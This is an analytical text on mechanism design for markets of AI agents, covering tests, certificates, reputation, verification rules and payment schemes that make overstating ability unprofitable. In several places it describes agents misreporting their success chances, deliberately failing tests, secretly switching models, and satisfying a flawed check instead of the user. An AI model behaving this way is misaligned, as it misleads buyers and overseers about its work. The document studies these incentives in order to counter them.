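The buyer can create such a credential by giving agents tasks whose answers it already has. Suppose it sets ten tasks and requires at least nine correct answers. An agent that succeeds on 92% of tasks has an 81% chance of passing, compared with 38% for an agent that succeeds on 80% and 2% for one that succeeds on 55%. Ten tasks are therefore enough to reject most poor agents, but a fairly good agent will still often pass.

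The test also has to make repeated attempts expensive. The 55% agent needs about 43 tries on average to pass, so at 10 dollars a try, faking costs 430 dollars. That is far more than the 37 dollars gained on one job, but an operator that can use the credential for many jobs recovers the cost after twelve. The buyer can limit attempts and make results expire, although a limit does little if the operator can return under another name.

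An operator that recognises a test can also use its best model for the test and a cheaper one for paid work. The buyer can hide tests among ordinary jobs, but then it pays for work it doesn't need. Mittal adds that good tests are expensive to write and that having every buyer repeat them is wasteful.

### Certificates from third parties

With attestation, an independent party tests the agent once and signs the result, and the agent shows the certificate to every buyer, so buyers don't each have to repeat the test. Prakash proposes labeling each quality claim with its source: the agent's own statement, results from earlier jobs, a third party's certificate or an outside benchmark. A router could then ignore the agents' own statements. The proposal doesn't specify who would issue certificates or when they would expire.

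An operator might bribe the certifier, so Mittal proposes making certificates reproducible. Each certificate would name a public benchmark, include a full transcript of the test, and be recorded in a public log. Anyone could then expose invented results by rerunning the test, but that would not reveal whether the certifier had chosen tasks that favored the agent. Buyers can detect this by comparing the certifier's predictions with the results of their own jobs, though the operator benefits from the bribe until they have enough results. For work that nobody can easily repeat, buyers still have to trust the certifier.

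Even an honest certificate may be a poor guide to how well an agent will do a particular job. Zhang and colleagues say the link between benchmark scores and real-world performance is often tenuous. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate was far lower on the harder of the two software benchmarks described earlier, so a buyer with harder work who relied on a certificate based on the easier one would have greatly overestimated the model's ability.

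### Reputation, new names and swapped models

Reputation is based on the results of paid work, so it needs no special tests, but buyers have to suffer some failures to build it. Mittal argues that it also raises the cost of overclaiming, because an agent that buyers catch loses the higher pay it would have gone on earning. That loss is not enough to deter an unreliable agent. In the example above, such an agent would earn 55 dollars a job by being honest, so if it lies and earns 92 until buyers catch it and 55 afterwards, it still comes out ahead.

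The threat works only if getting caught leaves the agent worse off than honesty would have, for instance because nobody hires it again. Let d be the weight its operator gives to the next job's income relative to this one's, and q the chance that buyers catch the agent on any given job. If the agent's own costs are negligible, overclaiming doesn't pay when

55 × dq / (1 − d) > 37.

An operator that plans to stay in the market, with d = 0.9, will be honest if q is above about 7.5%. With d = 0.5, q has to be above 67%.

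Excluding an agent has little effect if its operator can register again under a new name. Buyers can respond by paying unknown agents less or testing them more, but this also burdens honest newcomers, who already start at a disadvantage. *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) cites research on human freelancers in which early reviews had a disproportionate effect on later opportunities. It describes the agent marketplaces that opened in early 2026 as cheap to enter, with limited verification and only basic reputation systems. A marketplace can make starting over harder by attaching an agent's record to the operator's legal identity or payment account, so that it follows the operator from one agent to the next, or by requiring a deposit.

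An operator can also change an agent's model without changing its name. Suppose an agent has succeeded on 92 of 100 jobs when its operator moves it to a cheaper model that succeeds 55% of the time. After 20 more jobs, its lifetime success rate will still be about 86%, while its average over the last 20 will be about 55%. Recent results reveal the change sooner, but they are noisier. Even if the model hadn't changed, the agent's 20-job average would typically vary by about six points.

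Mittal proposes that certificates expire after a set time and whenever the model version changes. The second rule depends on somebody disclosing the change, and an operator that changes models to save money has no reason to disclose it. Hidden test tasks can help detect undisclosed changes. If the provider changed the model, all agents that use it may change at once, so a buyer that knows which agents share a base model can combine their results and notice sooner.

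### A simulated labour market with reputation

Chiu and colleagues built a simulated freelance market to study how agents behave when clients see reputations. In the main comparison, eight language models and two fixed bidding programs competed for 100 rounds over a catalogue of 16 jobs in four skills. Each round, an agent could bid on up to five jobs or give up bidding to train one skill. Agents made no claims about their ability. Clients saw only each agent's price and its reputation R for the skill, and ranked bids by

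score = R^(1 − w) / (bid ÷ budget)^w,

where w is the weight on price, normally 0.4. Reputation came from past scores, with older ones counting for less, blended with the recent average for all agents in that skill. A newcomer therefore starts at the average. If that is 0.6 and carries the weight of one job, a first score of 0.9 raises the newcomer's reputation to 0.75, and a first score of 0.3 lowers it to 0.45. This gives newcomers a fair chance, but any agent with a below-average reputation would gain by re-registering. The simulation did not let agents do that.

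The reported experiments vary how much clients care about reputation, but do not compare the market with one that has no reputation system. Agents running GPT-5 with a prompt to think strategically bid 93% of the budget when clients cared mostly about reputation, and 62% when clients cared mostly about price. The agents also trained more when reputation mattered more. Clients did worse at both extremes, because strong price competition left agents less skilled and weak price competition let them charge more. Agents whose prompts told them to assess their own strengths had an average market share of 14.8%, compared with 10.2% for those without this instruction.

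Reputation can also concentrate work, because a successful agent can take several jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents earn the same and approaches 1 when one earns everything. With four skills, the coefficient rose from 0.50 in a market of 8 agents to 0.66 in a market of 64. With 16 skills, it was 0.57 in the larger market, since more agents could specialise. They suggest that a platform could give agents with lower reputations a better chance of getting jobs, which would also help newcomers build a record.

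These reputations were more trustworthy than real ones are likely to be. Whenever an agent trained, the simulation published the agent's exact new skill level and counted that level towards its reputation. Agents could not inflate this figure, so the results show how agents respond to accurate reputations, but not whether reputation would expose false claims.

### Where to spend a few checks

Sometimes the buyer cannot adjust payments to encourage honesty, for example when a company assigns work among its own teams' agents or pays a fixed fee. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out how such a buyer should use checks. It assumes that there is one task, that every agent wants it, and that a check costs money but reveals an agent's true value to the buyer. The buyer does best by choosing one favoured agent and a threshold. If every other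 agent's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favoured agent gets the task without a check. Otherwise, the buyer checks the agent whose claimed value minus checking cost is highest, and gives it the task only if the claim is true.

Suppose success is worth 100 dollars and a check costs 10. An established agent has either a 50% or a 70% chance of success, depending on the task, so it is worth 60 dollars on average. Two newcomers also want the job. The best threshold in this case is 60 dollars:

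- If the newcomers claim 65% and 40%, they are worth at most 55 and 30 dollars after a check. The established agent gets the job unchecked.
- If one newcomer claims 90%, it would be worth 80 dollars after a check. The buyer checks it, and gives the job to the established agent if the claim is false.

A newcomer cannot gain by lying because it never gets the job without a check, and the established agent cannot gain because its claim never affects the outcome in this example. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that the agent to favour tends to be expensive to check, have a high expected value or vary little. An agent with a long, steady record fits this description, but a newcomer can still win if it makes a strong claim and a check confirms it.

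The reasoning assumes that checks are perfect. An honest newcomer with low ability gets nothing under this rule, so even a 2% chance of fooling a ten-task test makes lying worthwhile unless the agent is penalized for failing. The threshold also depends on what the buyer knows about the spread of each agent's ability. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) studies rules that are robust to uncertainty about what agents know, and finds that an optimal rule is simply to give the task to the agent with the highest expected value. A buyer with good records and little confidence in the agents' self-knowledge could do the same.

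A buyer with many similar tasks may be able to check fewer agents than it has tasks. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) shows why the buyer should then award some of the tasks by lottery. Suppose 30 agents each want one of ten tasks and the buyer can check four agents. If the buyer chose the ten agents with the highest claims and checked four of them at random, a liar among the ten would keep its task 60% of the time, while an honest agent with low ability would get nothing. Suppose the buyer instead checks the four agents with the highest claims, gives them tasks if they are honest, and draws lots among the other 26 for the remaining six tasks. An honest low-ability agent now has a 23% chance of getting a task, and a liar that makes one of the top four claims has none.

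That rule is stricter than necessary, so the buyer can award more tasks on merit. Erlanson and Kleiner's best rule uses two cutoffs. An agent whose claim is above the higher cutoff wins if the claim is among the ten highest, and an agent whose claim is between the cutoffs wins only if it is among the four highest. The buyer checks up to four of these winners at random and allocates any remaining tasks by lottery. The cutoffs must leave enough tasks in the lottery that a low-ability agent does as well by being honest as by lying and hoping to avoid a check. The rule assumes that each agent wants only one task, but an operator could enter many copies of an agent to get more chances in the lottery.

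Buyers of AI work often learn whether a claim was true only after the job is done. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this case when the buyer can punish a false claim only to a limited extent. With many bidders, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks from the shortlist at random. With few bidders, the highest claim wins, but the buyer sets a maximum and minimum claim. Both rules weaken the incentive to exaggerate, but they also make the buyer less able to pick the best agent.

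### When agents claim too little

These rules assume that agents have an incentive to win work by claiming too much. Some models claim too little, as GPT-5.2 did in MarketBench and Claude Opus 5 usually did when scoring its finished programs. Neither model had anything to gain by this, so these look like sincere mistakes and aren't evidence that agents strategically understate their ability.

A bidder could still have reasons to understate its ability. If a company pays a fixed 20 dollars and assigns each task to the agent with the highest stated ability, an agent whose cost is 30 dollars does better by claiming to be bad at the work. An agent may also understate its chances to justify a higher price. With a 2-dollar penalty for failure, the break-even formula adds 50 cents to the bid of an agent with an 80% chance of success, but 2 dollars if the agent claims 50%. An agent without close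 rivals could still win at that price. A reputation system that rewards agents for beating their forecasts also encourages understatement. The buyer can remove this incentive by using the Brier score, which penalises errors in both directions.

Tests are less useful for detecting understated ability, because an agent can deliberately fail a task it could have solved. Although a high score is good evidence of ability, a low one may only mean that the agent didn't want the job. The buyer can compare a low score with the agent's results on well-paid work, where it had more reason to do its best.

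## Paying by results so that overstating ability loses money

Testing agents before the award costs money, and even a good test can't show whether an agent is right about the job at hand. The finished job gives some evidence of that, so the buyer can use an outcome-contingent payment, which depends on whether the work passes its check. The payment rule has to make agents lose money on false claims, and a fixed sum for success is not enough to do that. Under the flawed rule from Porter and colleagues described earlier, an agent with no costs that wins and then fails is no worse off than if it had lost the auction, so it risks nothing by claiming certainty.

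### Deriving the payment

In the repaired rule, the buyer picks the agent with the highest reported surplus, Vp − c, and makes no award if no agent reports a positive surplus. The winner receives V − H if the work passes and pays the buyer H if it fails. H is the runner-up's reported surplus, or zero if no other agent reports a positive surplus.

A winner whose true chance is p and whose true cost is c therefore expects a profit of

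p(V − H) + (1 − p)(−H) − c = (Vp − c) − H.

The winner's profit is its true surplus minus H, the runner-up's reported surplus. An agent's own report affects only whether it wins, not how much it earns from winning. Winning is profitable if the agent's true surplus is above H and loses money if it is below. An honest report wins only when winning is profitable, so no other report can do better, whatever the rivals report.

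In the first example, three agents bid for a 100-dollar task: A (a 90% chance of success at a cost of 30 dollars), B (60%, 10 dollars) and C (50%, 30 dollars). If all are honest, A wins with a surplus of 60 dollars, and H is B's surplus of 50. A receives 50 dollars if it succeeds and owes 50 if it fails, so its expected profit is 45 − 5 − 30 = 10 dollars. The table shows what happens when one agent misreports its chance of success and the others are honest. The last column gives that agent's profit when its pay depends on its stated chance instead of the result.

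| Report | Reported surplus | Pay on success | Pay on failure | Expected profit | Profit if pay follows the stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A states 90% (honest) | $60 | $50 | −$50 | $10 | $10 |
| A states 100% | $70 | $50 | −$50 | $10 | $20 |
| A states 75% | $45 | loses | loses | $0 | $0 |
| B states 95% | $85 | $40 | −$60 | −$10 | $25 |
| C states 100% | $70 | $40 | −$60 | −$40 | $10 |

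B's false claim wins it a contract that pays 40 dollars for success and costs 60 for failure. At B's true 60% chance of success, these average out to zero, so B loses on average the 10 dollars it spends on the work. A gains nothing by exaggerating, since it would have won on the same terms anyway.

### Who carries the risk

In effect, the winner pays the buyer H for the task and collects V if it succeeds, so the buyer ends up with H either way. When A wins, the buyer either gets work worth 100 dollars and pays A 50 dollars, or gets no useful work and receives 50 dollars from A.

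An overconfident winner therefore bears any resulting loss itself. Gemini 3 Pro predicted that it would solve 99% of the harder software tasks described earlier, but it solved 22%. Suppose an agent with that record and a cost of 10 dollars bid against A, B and C. It would win with a reported surplus of 89 dollars and owe H = 60, so its average profit would be 22 − 10 − 60 = −48 dollars a job. Its operator would have a strong reason to correct the forecasts. Until then, the buyer would still receive its 60 dollars, but the task would go to an agent that produces an average surplus of only 12 dollars.

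The rule also gives the winner a reason to do the work well, because success is worth the full 100 dollars to it. If A could raise its chance of success from 90% to 97% by spending another 5 dollars, it would do so, because the extra 7 percentage points are worth 7 dollars. Porter and colleagues add that many of their results still hold, for the same reason, when agents can fail deliberately to save effort. A would save 30 dollars by not trying, but would give up an expected 90 dollars.

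All this assumes that an agent that fails a job pays what it owes. A failed job costs A 80 dollars, including its own expenses, and the next section deals with operators that walk away from such losses. The buyer's gain also depends on competition. If A were the only bidder, H would be zero and A would keep the whole surplus of 60 dollars. As in Vickrey's auction, a dishonest buyer could invent a runner-up. If the invented bid had a surplus of 59 dollars, A would keep 1 dollar instead of 10. Bidders acting together can lower H, which a later section discusses.

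### Honest scores and honest forecasts

The rule gives agents a reason to report their surplus honestly, but not p and c separately. A could state a 100% chance and a cost of 40 dollars instead of 90% and 30 dollars. Its score would still be 60, and the award and payment would not change. Chen and colleagues claim truthfulness only for the combined score in their version.

This matters if the buyer also corrects stated chances with a calibrator. Suppose A's operator has already corrected its forecasts and honestly states 90%, but the buyer's calibrator, fitted to older bids, lowers this to 70%. A's score falls to 40 and B wins. An operator that knows the calibrator's formula can offset the change by stating a cost of 10 dollars instead of 30. If the buyer keeps the formula secret, the operator can't do this reliably, and the job may go to the wrong agent.

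Some buyers need p itself, for example to decide whether to hire a backup. They can pay for it with the proper scoring rule that Hathidara used to train forecasts. For a stated chance r and a result y (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), the buyer adds a bonus of

k × [1 − (r − y)²]

dollars. On average, this comes to

k × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²],

which is highest when r = p. Misstating the chance by 0.2 costs the agent 4% of k. The logarithmic scoring rule, another common choice, pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened. It punishes confident errors without limit, while the quadratic bonus never falls below zero.

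A small bonus for accuracy won't stop an agent from overstating its ability if the payment rule rewards overstatement by a larger amount. If the buyer pays a fixed 40 dollars for success and picks the agent that states the highest chance, B, with a true chance of 60% and a cost of 10 dollars, expects 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 dollars from winning. With k = 4, claiming 95% reduces B's expected bonus by only 49 cents.

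The bonus does work when the buyer adds it to the surplus-based payment. Each agent then does best by stating its true p but understating its cost by the bonus it expects if it wins, since winning is worth that much more. With k = 4, A expects a bonus of 3.64 dollars and B expects 3.04, so they report scores of 63.64 and 53.04. The expected bonus is always between three quarters of k and k, so it can change the award only if two agents' surpluses are within a quarter of k, here 1 dollar. The bonus costs the buyer little because B's higher score also raises H, and the buyer keeps 49.40 dollars on average instead of 50.

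A larger k would punish misstatements more, but would also make more of the awards depend on the bonus. Whatever the value of k, the bonus tests only the winner's forecast, because the losers never attempt the task. A buyer that wants reliable forecasts from the losers too has to pay for test tasks.

### Operators and buyers that care about risk

The derivation assumes that operators care only about expected profit. A's expected profit is 10 dollars, because it makes 20 dollars nine times in ten and loses 80 dollars otherwise. An operator that weighs losses three times as heavily as gains would value this at 18 − 24 = −6 dollars, so it would avoid winning by understating A's ability. B would get the job, and total surplus would fall by 10 dollars.

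Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2016), in *Fault Tolerant Mechanism Design for General Task Allocation*, study a general setting in which agents may care about one another's results. They prove that payments of this kind make honesty each agent's best policy, provided the others are honest, only if everyone is risk-neutral. Here, risk-neutral means that an agent's valuation is linear in each agent's chance of success. Otherwise, some agents will gain by lying in some but not all cases.

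The buyer's unusual preferences can also give an agent a reason to lie. Suppose the buyer dislikes unreliable agents and ranks bids by Vp² − c, but still pays V for success and deducts the runner-up's score either way. A's score is now 51. Another agent with a 70% chance of success and a cost of 10 dollars has an honest score of 39. By claiming 80%, it raises its score to 54, wins, and expects a profit of 70 − 51 − 10 = 9 dollars. It gains from exaggerating because the buyer ranks bids by one formula and pays by another.

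Chen and colleagues consider risk neutrality reasonable for providers that handle many queries, since each query is a small part of their business. If A won 100 jobs like this one and its failures were independent, it would expect to earn 1,000 dollars and would have less than a one in a thousand chance of losing money. But an agent that misunderstands one kind of task may fail at many of them, so its risk of losing money could be much larger.

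### Tasks that depend on one another

For a single task, the rule has four properties: each agent does best by reporting honestly, an honest agent never expects a loss, the buyer never expects a loss, and the award maximises total surplus. A buyer with several tasks can run the same auction for each one if it values them separately. These guarantees no longer hold when tasks are worth more together or when one has to wait for another. Porter and colleagues prove that no rule can have all four properties when the buyer's value depends on the combination of tasks completed.

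The proof uses a product that is worth 3 dollars, but only if both of its parts are finished. Each of two agents can make one part, with certainty and at no cost. If the first agent's part cost 2 dollars to make, the product would still be worth making, and the buyer would have to pay that agent at least 2 dollars. An agent with no cost could claim to have a cost of 2 dollars, so the buyer must pay it at least 2 dollars as well to keep it honest. The same argument applies to the second agent, so the buyer pays at least 4 dollars for a product worth 3. Extending the single-task rule would raise the total to 6 dollars, because the product can't be made without both agents and each would therefore receive its full value of 3 dollars.

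A buyer can sometimes avoid this by auctioning the whole product as one task and leaving the winner to arrange the parts. That works only if several operators can take on the whole job.

Tasks done in sequence cause another difficulty, because one agent's costs and results depend on how reliable another agent really is. In Porter and colleagues' example, a buyer wants to send an object along a route with two legs and would gain 20 dollars if it arrived. Each leg costs 1 dollar to attempt and succeeds half the time. One agent can run the first leg or a direct route that works 10% of the time, and another agent can run the second leg. If the buyer chooses the two-leg route, the second agent receives 18 dollars if the object arrives and owes 2 dollars if it doesn't, even if the first agent lost it before the second could start. If both agents are honest, the second expects to make 2.50 dollars.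 But if the first agent is in fact sure to fail on its leg, the second always loses 2 dollars. It would do better to claim that it too is sure to fail, so that the buyer chooses the direct route.

Honest reporting is then an agent's best strategy only if the other agents are honest too. Porter and colleagues prove that when tasks both depend on one another and are worth more in combination, no stronger guarantee of honesty is possible without giving up the best allocation or sometimes making honest agents expect a loss.

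They do find a remedy if the buyer can verify each agent's cost after the work. The buyer reimburses that cost and gives every agent a small share of the surplus that the work actually produced. With a 5% share in the earlier auction, each of the three agents would gain 3.50 dollars if A succeeded and lose 1.50 if A failed. The buyer would keep 51 dollars of the expected 60-dollar surplus, and no agent could lose more than 1.50, compared with A's possible loss of 80 under the standard rule. The remedy also works for linked tasks, again provided the other agents are honest. But the incentive to be honest is weak. If B won by exaggerating, the expected surplus would drop to 50 dollars and B's expected share would fall by only 50 cents, which a good review might easily outweigh.

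### Asking agents about their rivals

An agent may be a poor judge of its own work. In *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2014) describe a rendering company that honestly reports a high success rate because it thinks its images are good enough for a film, but its client disagrees. In their mechanism, every agent can report on itself and every other agent, and the buyer combines these opinions into one estimate for each agent.

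This lets agents win by underrating their rivals. In one example, two agents with no costs compete for a task worth 1, and the buyer averages their opinions. Agent 1 rates itself at 0.6 and agent 2 at 1. Agent 2 rates itself at 0.6 and agent 1 at 0.8. Agent 2 should win, because its average is 0.8 and agent 1's is 0.7. But if agent 1 rates agent 2 at 0 instead, agent 2's average falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins. Agent 1 still gains from the lie if the buyer calculates H from agent 2's reports alone, to keep agent 1's opinions out of agent 1's payment. H is then 0.6, and agent 1 expects a profit of 0.1.

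The buyer can fix this by giving the losers a stake in the result too. It pays each agent an amount that rises and falls with the surplus the winner produces, minus a charge that does not depend on that agent's own reports. Each agent's expected payment is then highest when the buyer chooses the best agent, even if that is a rival. When all ratings lie between 0.6 and 0.8, the buyer can set the charge at 0.6, so each of the two agents receives 0.4 if the winner succeeds and owes 0.6 if it fails.

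Paying the losers can be expensive. If the winner has a 0.8 chance of success, the two agents together expect to receive 0.4, half the expected value of the work. With five agents and the same charge, they would expect 1.0, which is more than the work's expected value. Ramchurn and colleagues consider lowering the charges to keep less reliable agents willing to take part, but this increases the total payment further. Paying losers also attracts bidders that don't intend to do the work.

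Zhao and colleagues prove that when a buyer combines opinions, the resulting estimate must be linear in each one. Weighted averages and products meet this condition, but the highest, lowest or median opinion does not. A buyer with enough results of its own can avoid the whole problem by using those instead of opinions from parties that might gain from the award.

### When the check makes mistakes

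So far we have assumed that the buyer's check is always right. In practice, a test suite may miss a bug, and a language model used as a judge may rate a polished wrong answer above a correct one. Chen and colleagues adapt the rule to this case in their Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism, EA-RAM. The buyer pays the winner V if the check accepts the work and nothing if it doesn't, minus the runner-up's score in either case. An agent's expected payment therefore depends on its chance of passing the check rather than its chance of being right. If it believes its chance of passing is g, its best bid is a score of Vg − c.

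Suppose A's work is right 90% of the time but the check accepts it only 70% of the time, while B's work is right 60% of the time but the check accepts it 85% of the time. If both agents know this and bid honestly, A bids a score of 40 and B bids 75. B wins and expects to earn 85 − 40 − 10 = 35 dollars. The total surplus is 50 dollars instead of 60, and the buyer's share falls from 50 dollars to 15.

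Write h for the winner's actual chance of passing the check. The buyer's expected gain is then

H + V(p − h).

The buyer can lose money if the check accepts too much bad work and the runner-up's score is low. Chen and colleagues give two conditions, either of which prevents this. The first is that the check accepts winners' work no more often, on average, than the work is correct. The second is that the runner-up's average score is at least V times a limit on the check's error. Chen and colleagues also show that the surplus lost by choosing the wrong agent is at most V times the sum of two gaps, one for the best agent and one for the winner. Each gap is the difference between the agent's believed chance of passing and its true chance of success. In the example, the bound is 100 × (0.20 + 0.25) = 45 dollars, and the actual loss is 10 dollars.

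The proof that honest scores are best assumes that agents are risk-neutral, that the task's value is public, and that the buyer fixes its check in advance. It also assumes that learning a rival's score would not change an agent's estimate of its own chance of passing. That assumption is doubtful when agents face the same task. A low score from a capable rival may mean that the task is harder than it looks, and an agent that wins because its rivals reported low scores may have been too optimistic. Chen and colleagues prove that if learning the highest rival score would change an agent's estimate by at most δ, the agent can gain at most Vδ by misreporting. For a 100-dollar task and a δ of 0.05, that is 5 dollars, half of A's honest profit in the earlier auction. For agents on the same base model, δ could well be larger, because they are likely to misjudge the same tasks.

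In simulations with five sellers, EA-RAM lost little surplus as the check became less accurate, while an auction whose sellers ignored the check's errors did much worse. The larger experiment used recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on six benchmarks. Chen and colleagues compared the auction with five centralised routers, scoring each by its average quality over a range of costs. The auction scored 80.5 on programming, where the best router scored 77.5, and 67.3 on mathematics, where the best router scored 65.6. On the other four benchmarks, it led by less than half a point. The auction's programming score rose to 82.1 when sellers also used results from similar past questions in their forecasts, which supports the idea that operators can contribute information the buyer lacks.

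However, small neural networks trained on past results made the forecasts instead of the models themselves, and no seller tried to gain by misreporting. The experiments show that an auction can route queries well when bids are honest and fairly accurate, but they do not test whether the payments produce such bids. Chen and colleagues also warn that the auction shows every query to all bidders, and that operators may learn to satisfy the check instead of the user. The payment rule encourages this, since an operator earns as much from fooling the check as from doing better work.

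### Scoring auctions

Buyers of physical goods have long used a related method, the scoring auction, in which suppliers offer a price and a quality, and a public formula combines them into a score. Che (1993), in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions*, analysed cases in which the supplier with the highest score wins and either delivers what it offered or only has to match the runner-up's score. The buyer can hold the supplier to a promised quality because it can inspect the goods. An AI agent's operator could make similar promises about delivery time or the number of tests the agent will run. But a buyer cannot tell from one result whether a promised 90% chance of success was accurate.

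Che also found that the buyer can do better by giving quality less weight in the formula than it is worth to the buyer, because this reduces the profits of the strongest suppliers. The same can happen in the auction among A, B and C. If the buyer announces a value of 80 dollars instead of the true 100 and uses it throughout, A's score is 42 and B's is 38. Honest bidding is still best, A still wins, and the buyer expects to keep 56 dollars instead of 50. But if the buyer announces 60 dollars, B wins by 26 to 24 and the buyer expects to keep only 48. A buyer needs a good idea of the bidders' abilities and costs to know how far it can safely understate the value.

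### Auctions on cost alone

In some recent systems for language models, providers report only their costs, and their ability is determined in other ways. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows*, propose STAR, which assigns the linked steps of a job to different providers. They assume that it is already known which providers are good enough for each step and how much work each step involves, so the only thing a provider knows privately is its cost per unit of work. A provider does best by reporting that cost honestly, because its pay for each unit of work is the highest cost it could have reported and still been given that unit.

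STAR also reduces the buyer's expected payments by using information about each provider's likely costs. Suppose provider X's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 40 dollars, and Y's anywhere from 20 to 60. If X's cost is 10 and Y's is 40, an ordinary second-price auction pays X 40 dollars. STAR handicaps X because X's costs tend to be lower than Y's. X would lose if it reported more than 30 dollars, so STAR pays it 30. The handicap sometimes gives the work to the more expensive provider. If X's cost were 35, Y would win despite costing 5 dollars more.

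In synthetic tests, this handicap cut the buyer's payments by 22% to 31% when providers' cost distributions had very different shapes, but by only 1% to 3% when all the distributions were uniform. In one test with large differences, payments fell by 27% while the actual cost of the work rose by 15%, so the buyer gained at the providers' expense and some resources were wasted. STAR doesn't protect the buyer from false claims of ability, because it treats a provider that got onto the list for a step by exaggerating as fully capable.

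*IEMAS*, by a different team (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), makes the opposite assumption about costs. Its intermediary meters each agent's token use and predicts its quality, speed and cost from past results. The abstract claims that the system produces truthful reports of capability, but the theorem covers only what clients say a task is worth to them, and assumes that the agents are honest. On a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, IEMAS cost 27% less than the cheapest of the five other routers tested. Much of that saving came from sending follow-up questions to agents that had already processed the earlier conversation, a method that does not depend on honest bids.

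## Handling bids below cost and inflated bills

The payment rule derived above makes exaggeration unprofitable because a winner that fails owes the buyer money. An operator that can close its account and leave without paying loses much of its reason to be honest. Porter and colleagues concede that fining winners that fail may be undesirable and that they do not know how to avoid it. An operator that bids below cost may also abandon the job, ask for more money halfway through, or recover the loss by inflating a bill that the buyer can't check.

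### Why an agent bids below its cost

There are four common reasons for a bid below cost, and each leaves different traces in a buyer's records.

| Reason | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Mistaken forecast | The agent underestimates its costs on unpaid test tasks too, and improves once it sees its own record |
| Gamble by an operator that can walk away | Low bids come mainly from operators with little at stake, which finish the jobs that go well and abandon the rest |
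| Plan to renegotiate | Low bids cluster on vaguely described tasks, and the final price is well above the bid |
| Subsidy to win market share or data | The operator finishes the work at the price it bid and absorbs the loss, job after job |

A subsidy doesn't harm the buyer on the job itself. The risk comes later, if rivals leave the market and the operator raises its price, or if the operator keeps data the buyer would rather not share.

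Researchers have studied public works to find out whether low cost estimates are mistakes or deliberate. Cantarelli, Chorus and Cunningham (2013), in *Explaining Cost Overruns of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects using a Signalling Game*, cite a survey of 258 transport projects, in which 86% cost more than forecast and the average overrun was 28%. They argue that poor data or methods would make forecasts too high as often as too low, and that optimistic forecasters would learn from experience. Because estimates had not improved in 70 years, they consider deliberate underestimation the main cause.

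The same reasoning is weaker for AI agents. Because of the winner's curse, winning bids tend to be too low even when bidders' errors average out to zero. The models that Bai and colleagues tested all forecast too few tokens, though they had nothing to gain by it. A better test is to compare an agent's forecasts in bids with its forecasts on unpaid tasks. If both are equally far off, the agent is probably mistaken, although a patient operator could deliberately understate both.

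### When the winner can walk away

Economists call an operator's ability to escape losses beyond some amount limited liability. Suppose an operator can lose at most L dollars after a failure, on top of what it has already spent on the work. As before, V is the value of the task, p the agent's chance of success, c its cost and H the runner-up's reported surplus. If L is less than H, the winner's expected profit is

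p(V − H) − (1 − p)L − c.

This falls to zero when H reaches

H* = V − [c + (1 − p)L] / p.

The agent does best by reporting a score of H*, since it then wins exactly when winning is profitable. Take agent B from the earlier auction, with a 60% chance of success, a cost of 10 dollars and a true surplus of 50 on a 100-dollar task:

| Most that B's operator can lose on a failure | B's best score to report |
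|---|---|
| $0 | 83.33 |
| $20 | 70 |
| $35 | 60 |
| $50 or more | 50 (honest) |

B's ability and cost are the same in every row. The operator with the least to lose makes the most aggressive bid.

If none of the three agents has to pay after a failure, A's best score is 66.67, B's is 83.33 and C's is 40. B wins instead of A, and total surplus falls from 60 dollars to 50. The buyer receives nothing when B fails, so it keeps 40 dollars on average, compared with 50 when every agent pays what it owes.

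*A Model of Auction Contracts with Liquidated Damages* (Waehrer, 1995) shows that bidders are more cautious when they forfeit more by defaulting. *High Bids and Broke Winners* (Zheng, 2001) finds that when borrowing is cheap, the bidder with the least money can outbid richer rivals and then go bankrupt. *Wild Bids* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2004) considers procurement, where a firm close to bankruptcy may bid very low because a contract could save it and a further loss would mostly fall on others.

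Board (2007) shows in *Bidding into the Red* that, with limited liability, a second-price auction produces more aggressive bids and more bankruptcies than a first-price auction, so an auctioneer that finds bankruptcy very costly should prefer first price. The surplus-based rule belongs to the second-price family, so a buyer that can't collect from failed agents and is badly hurt when a job collapses has a reason to avoid that rule.

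### Deposits and guarantees

The simplest remedy is to collect the money first. Suppose A honestly reports a surplus of 60 dollars, and B wins by claiming a 95% chance of success. B receives 40 dollars if it succeeds. If it owes nothing on failure, its expected profit is 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 dollars. If it loses a deposit of D dollars on failure, the profit is

14 − 0.4D.

A deposit of 35 dollars brings B's expected profit to zero, but it does not stop every bidder. An agent with no costs and a 50% chance of success would still expect to gain 0.5 × 40 − 0.5 × 35 = 2.50 dollars from beating A, although its surplus is only 50. In general, a bidder gains (1 − p)(H − D) dollars from being able to leave the rest of its debt unpaid. To remove this gain for every bidder that might fail, D must equal H, here 60 dollars. B then expects to lose 10 dollars, as it would if it always paid its debts.

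The buyer learns H only when the bids are in, so it can ask the winner for the deposit just before the work starts. A third party should hold the deposit and run the check. Otherwise a dishonest buyer could reject A's good work, keep the work, which is worth 100 dollars, and collect another 50 for the supposed failure.

Deposits also keep out small operators, so they benefit the buyer only if the strongest agents can afford them. A 50-dollar deposit held for a day costs only about 3 cents in interest, even at 20% a year, so for short jobs the difficulty is finding the cash. An operator with 500 dollars could run only ten such jobs at a time. If A drops out because it can't raise its deposit, B wins with an honest bid against C, whose surplus is 20 dollars. The buyer then keeps only 20 dollars, instead of the 40 it would have kept without deposits.

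A smaller deposit sometimes works better. With a 35-dollar deposit, A's best score is about 62.78 and B's is 60, so A wins and B's inflated score reduces A's pay. The buyer then keeps 57.50 dollars on average, more than it would keep with full deposits. But the buyer can safely choose a smaller deposit only if it knows roughly how good the agents are. A marketplace could instead start newcomers on small jobs and hold back part of their pay until they have built up a deposit.

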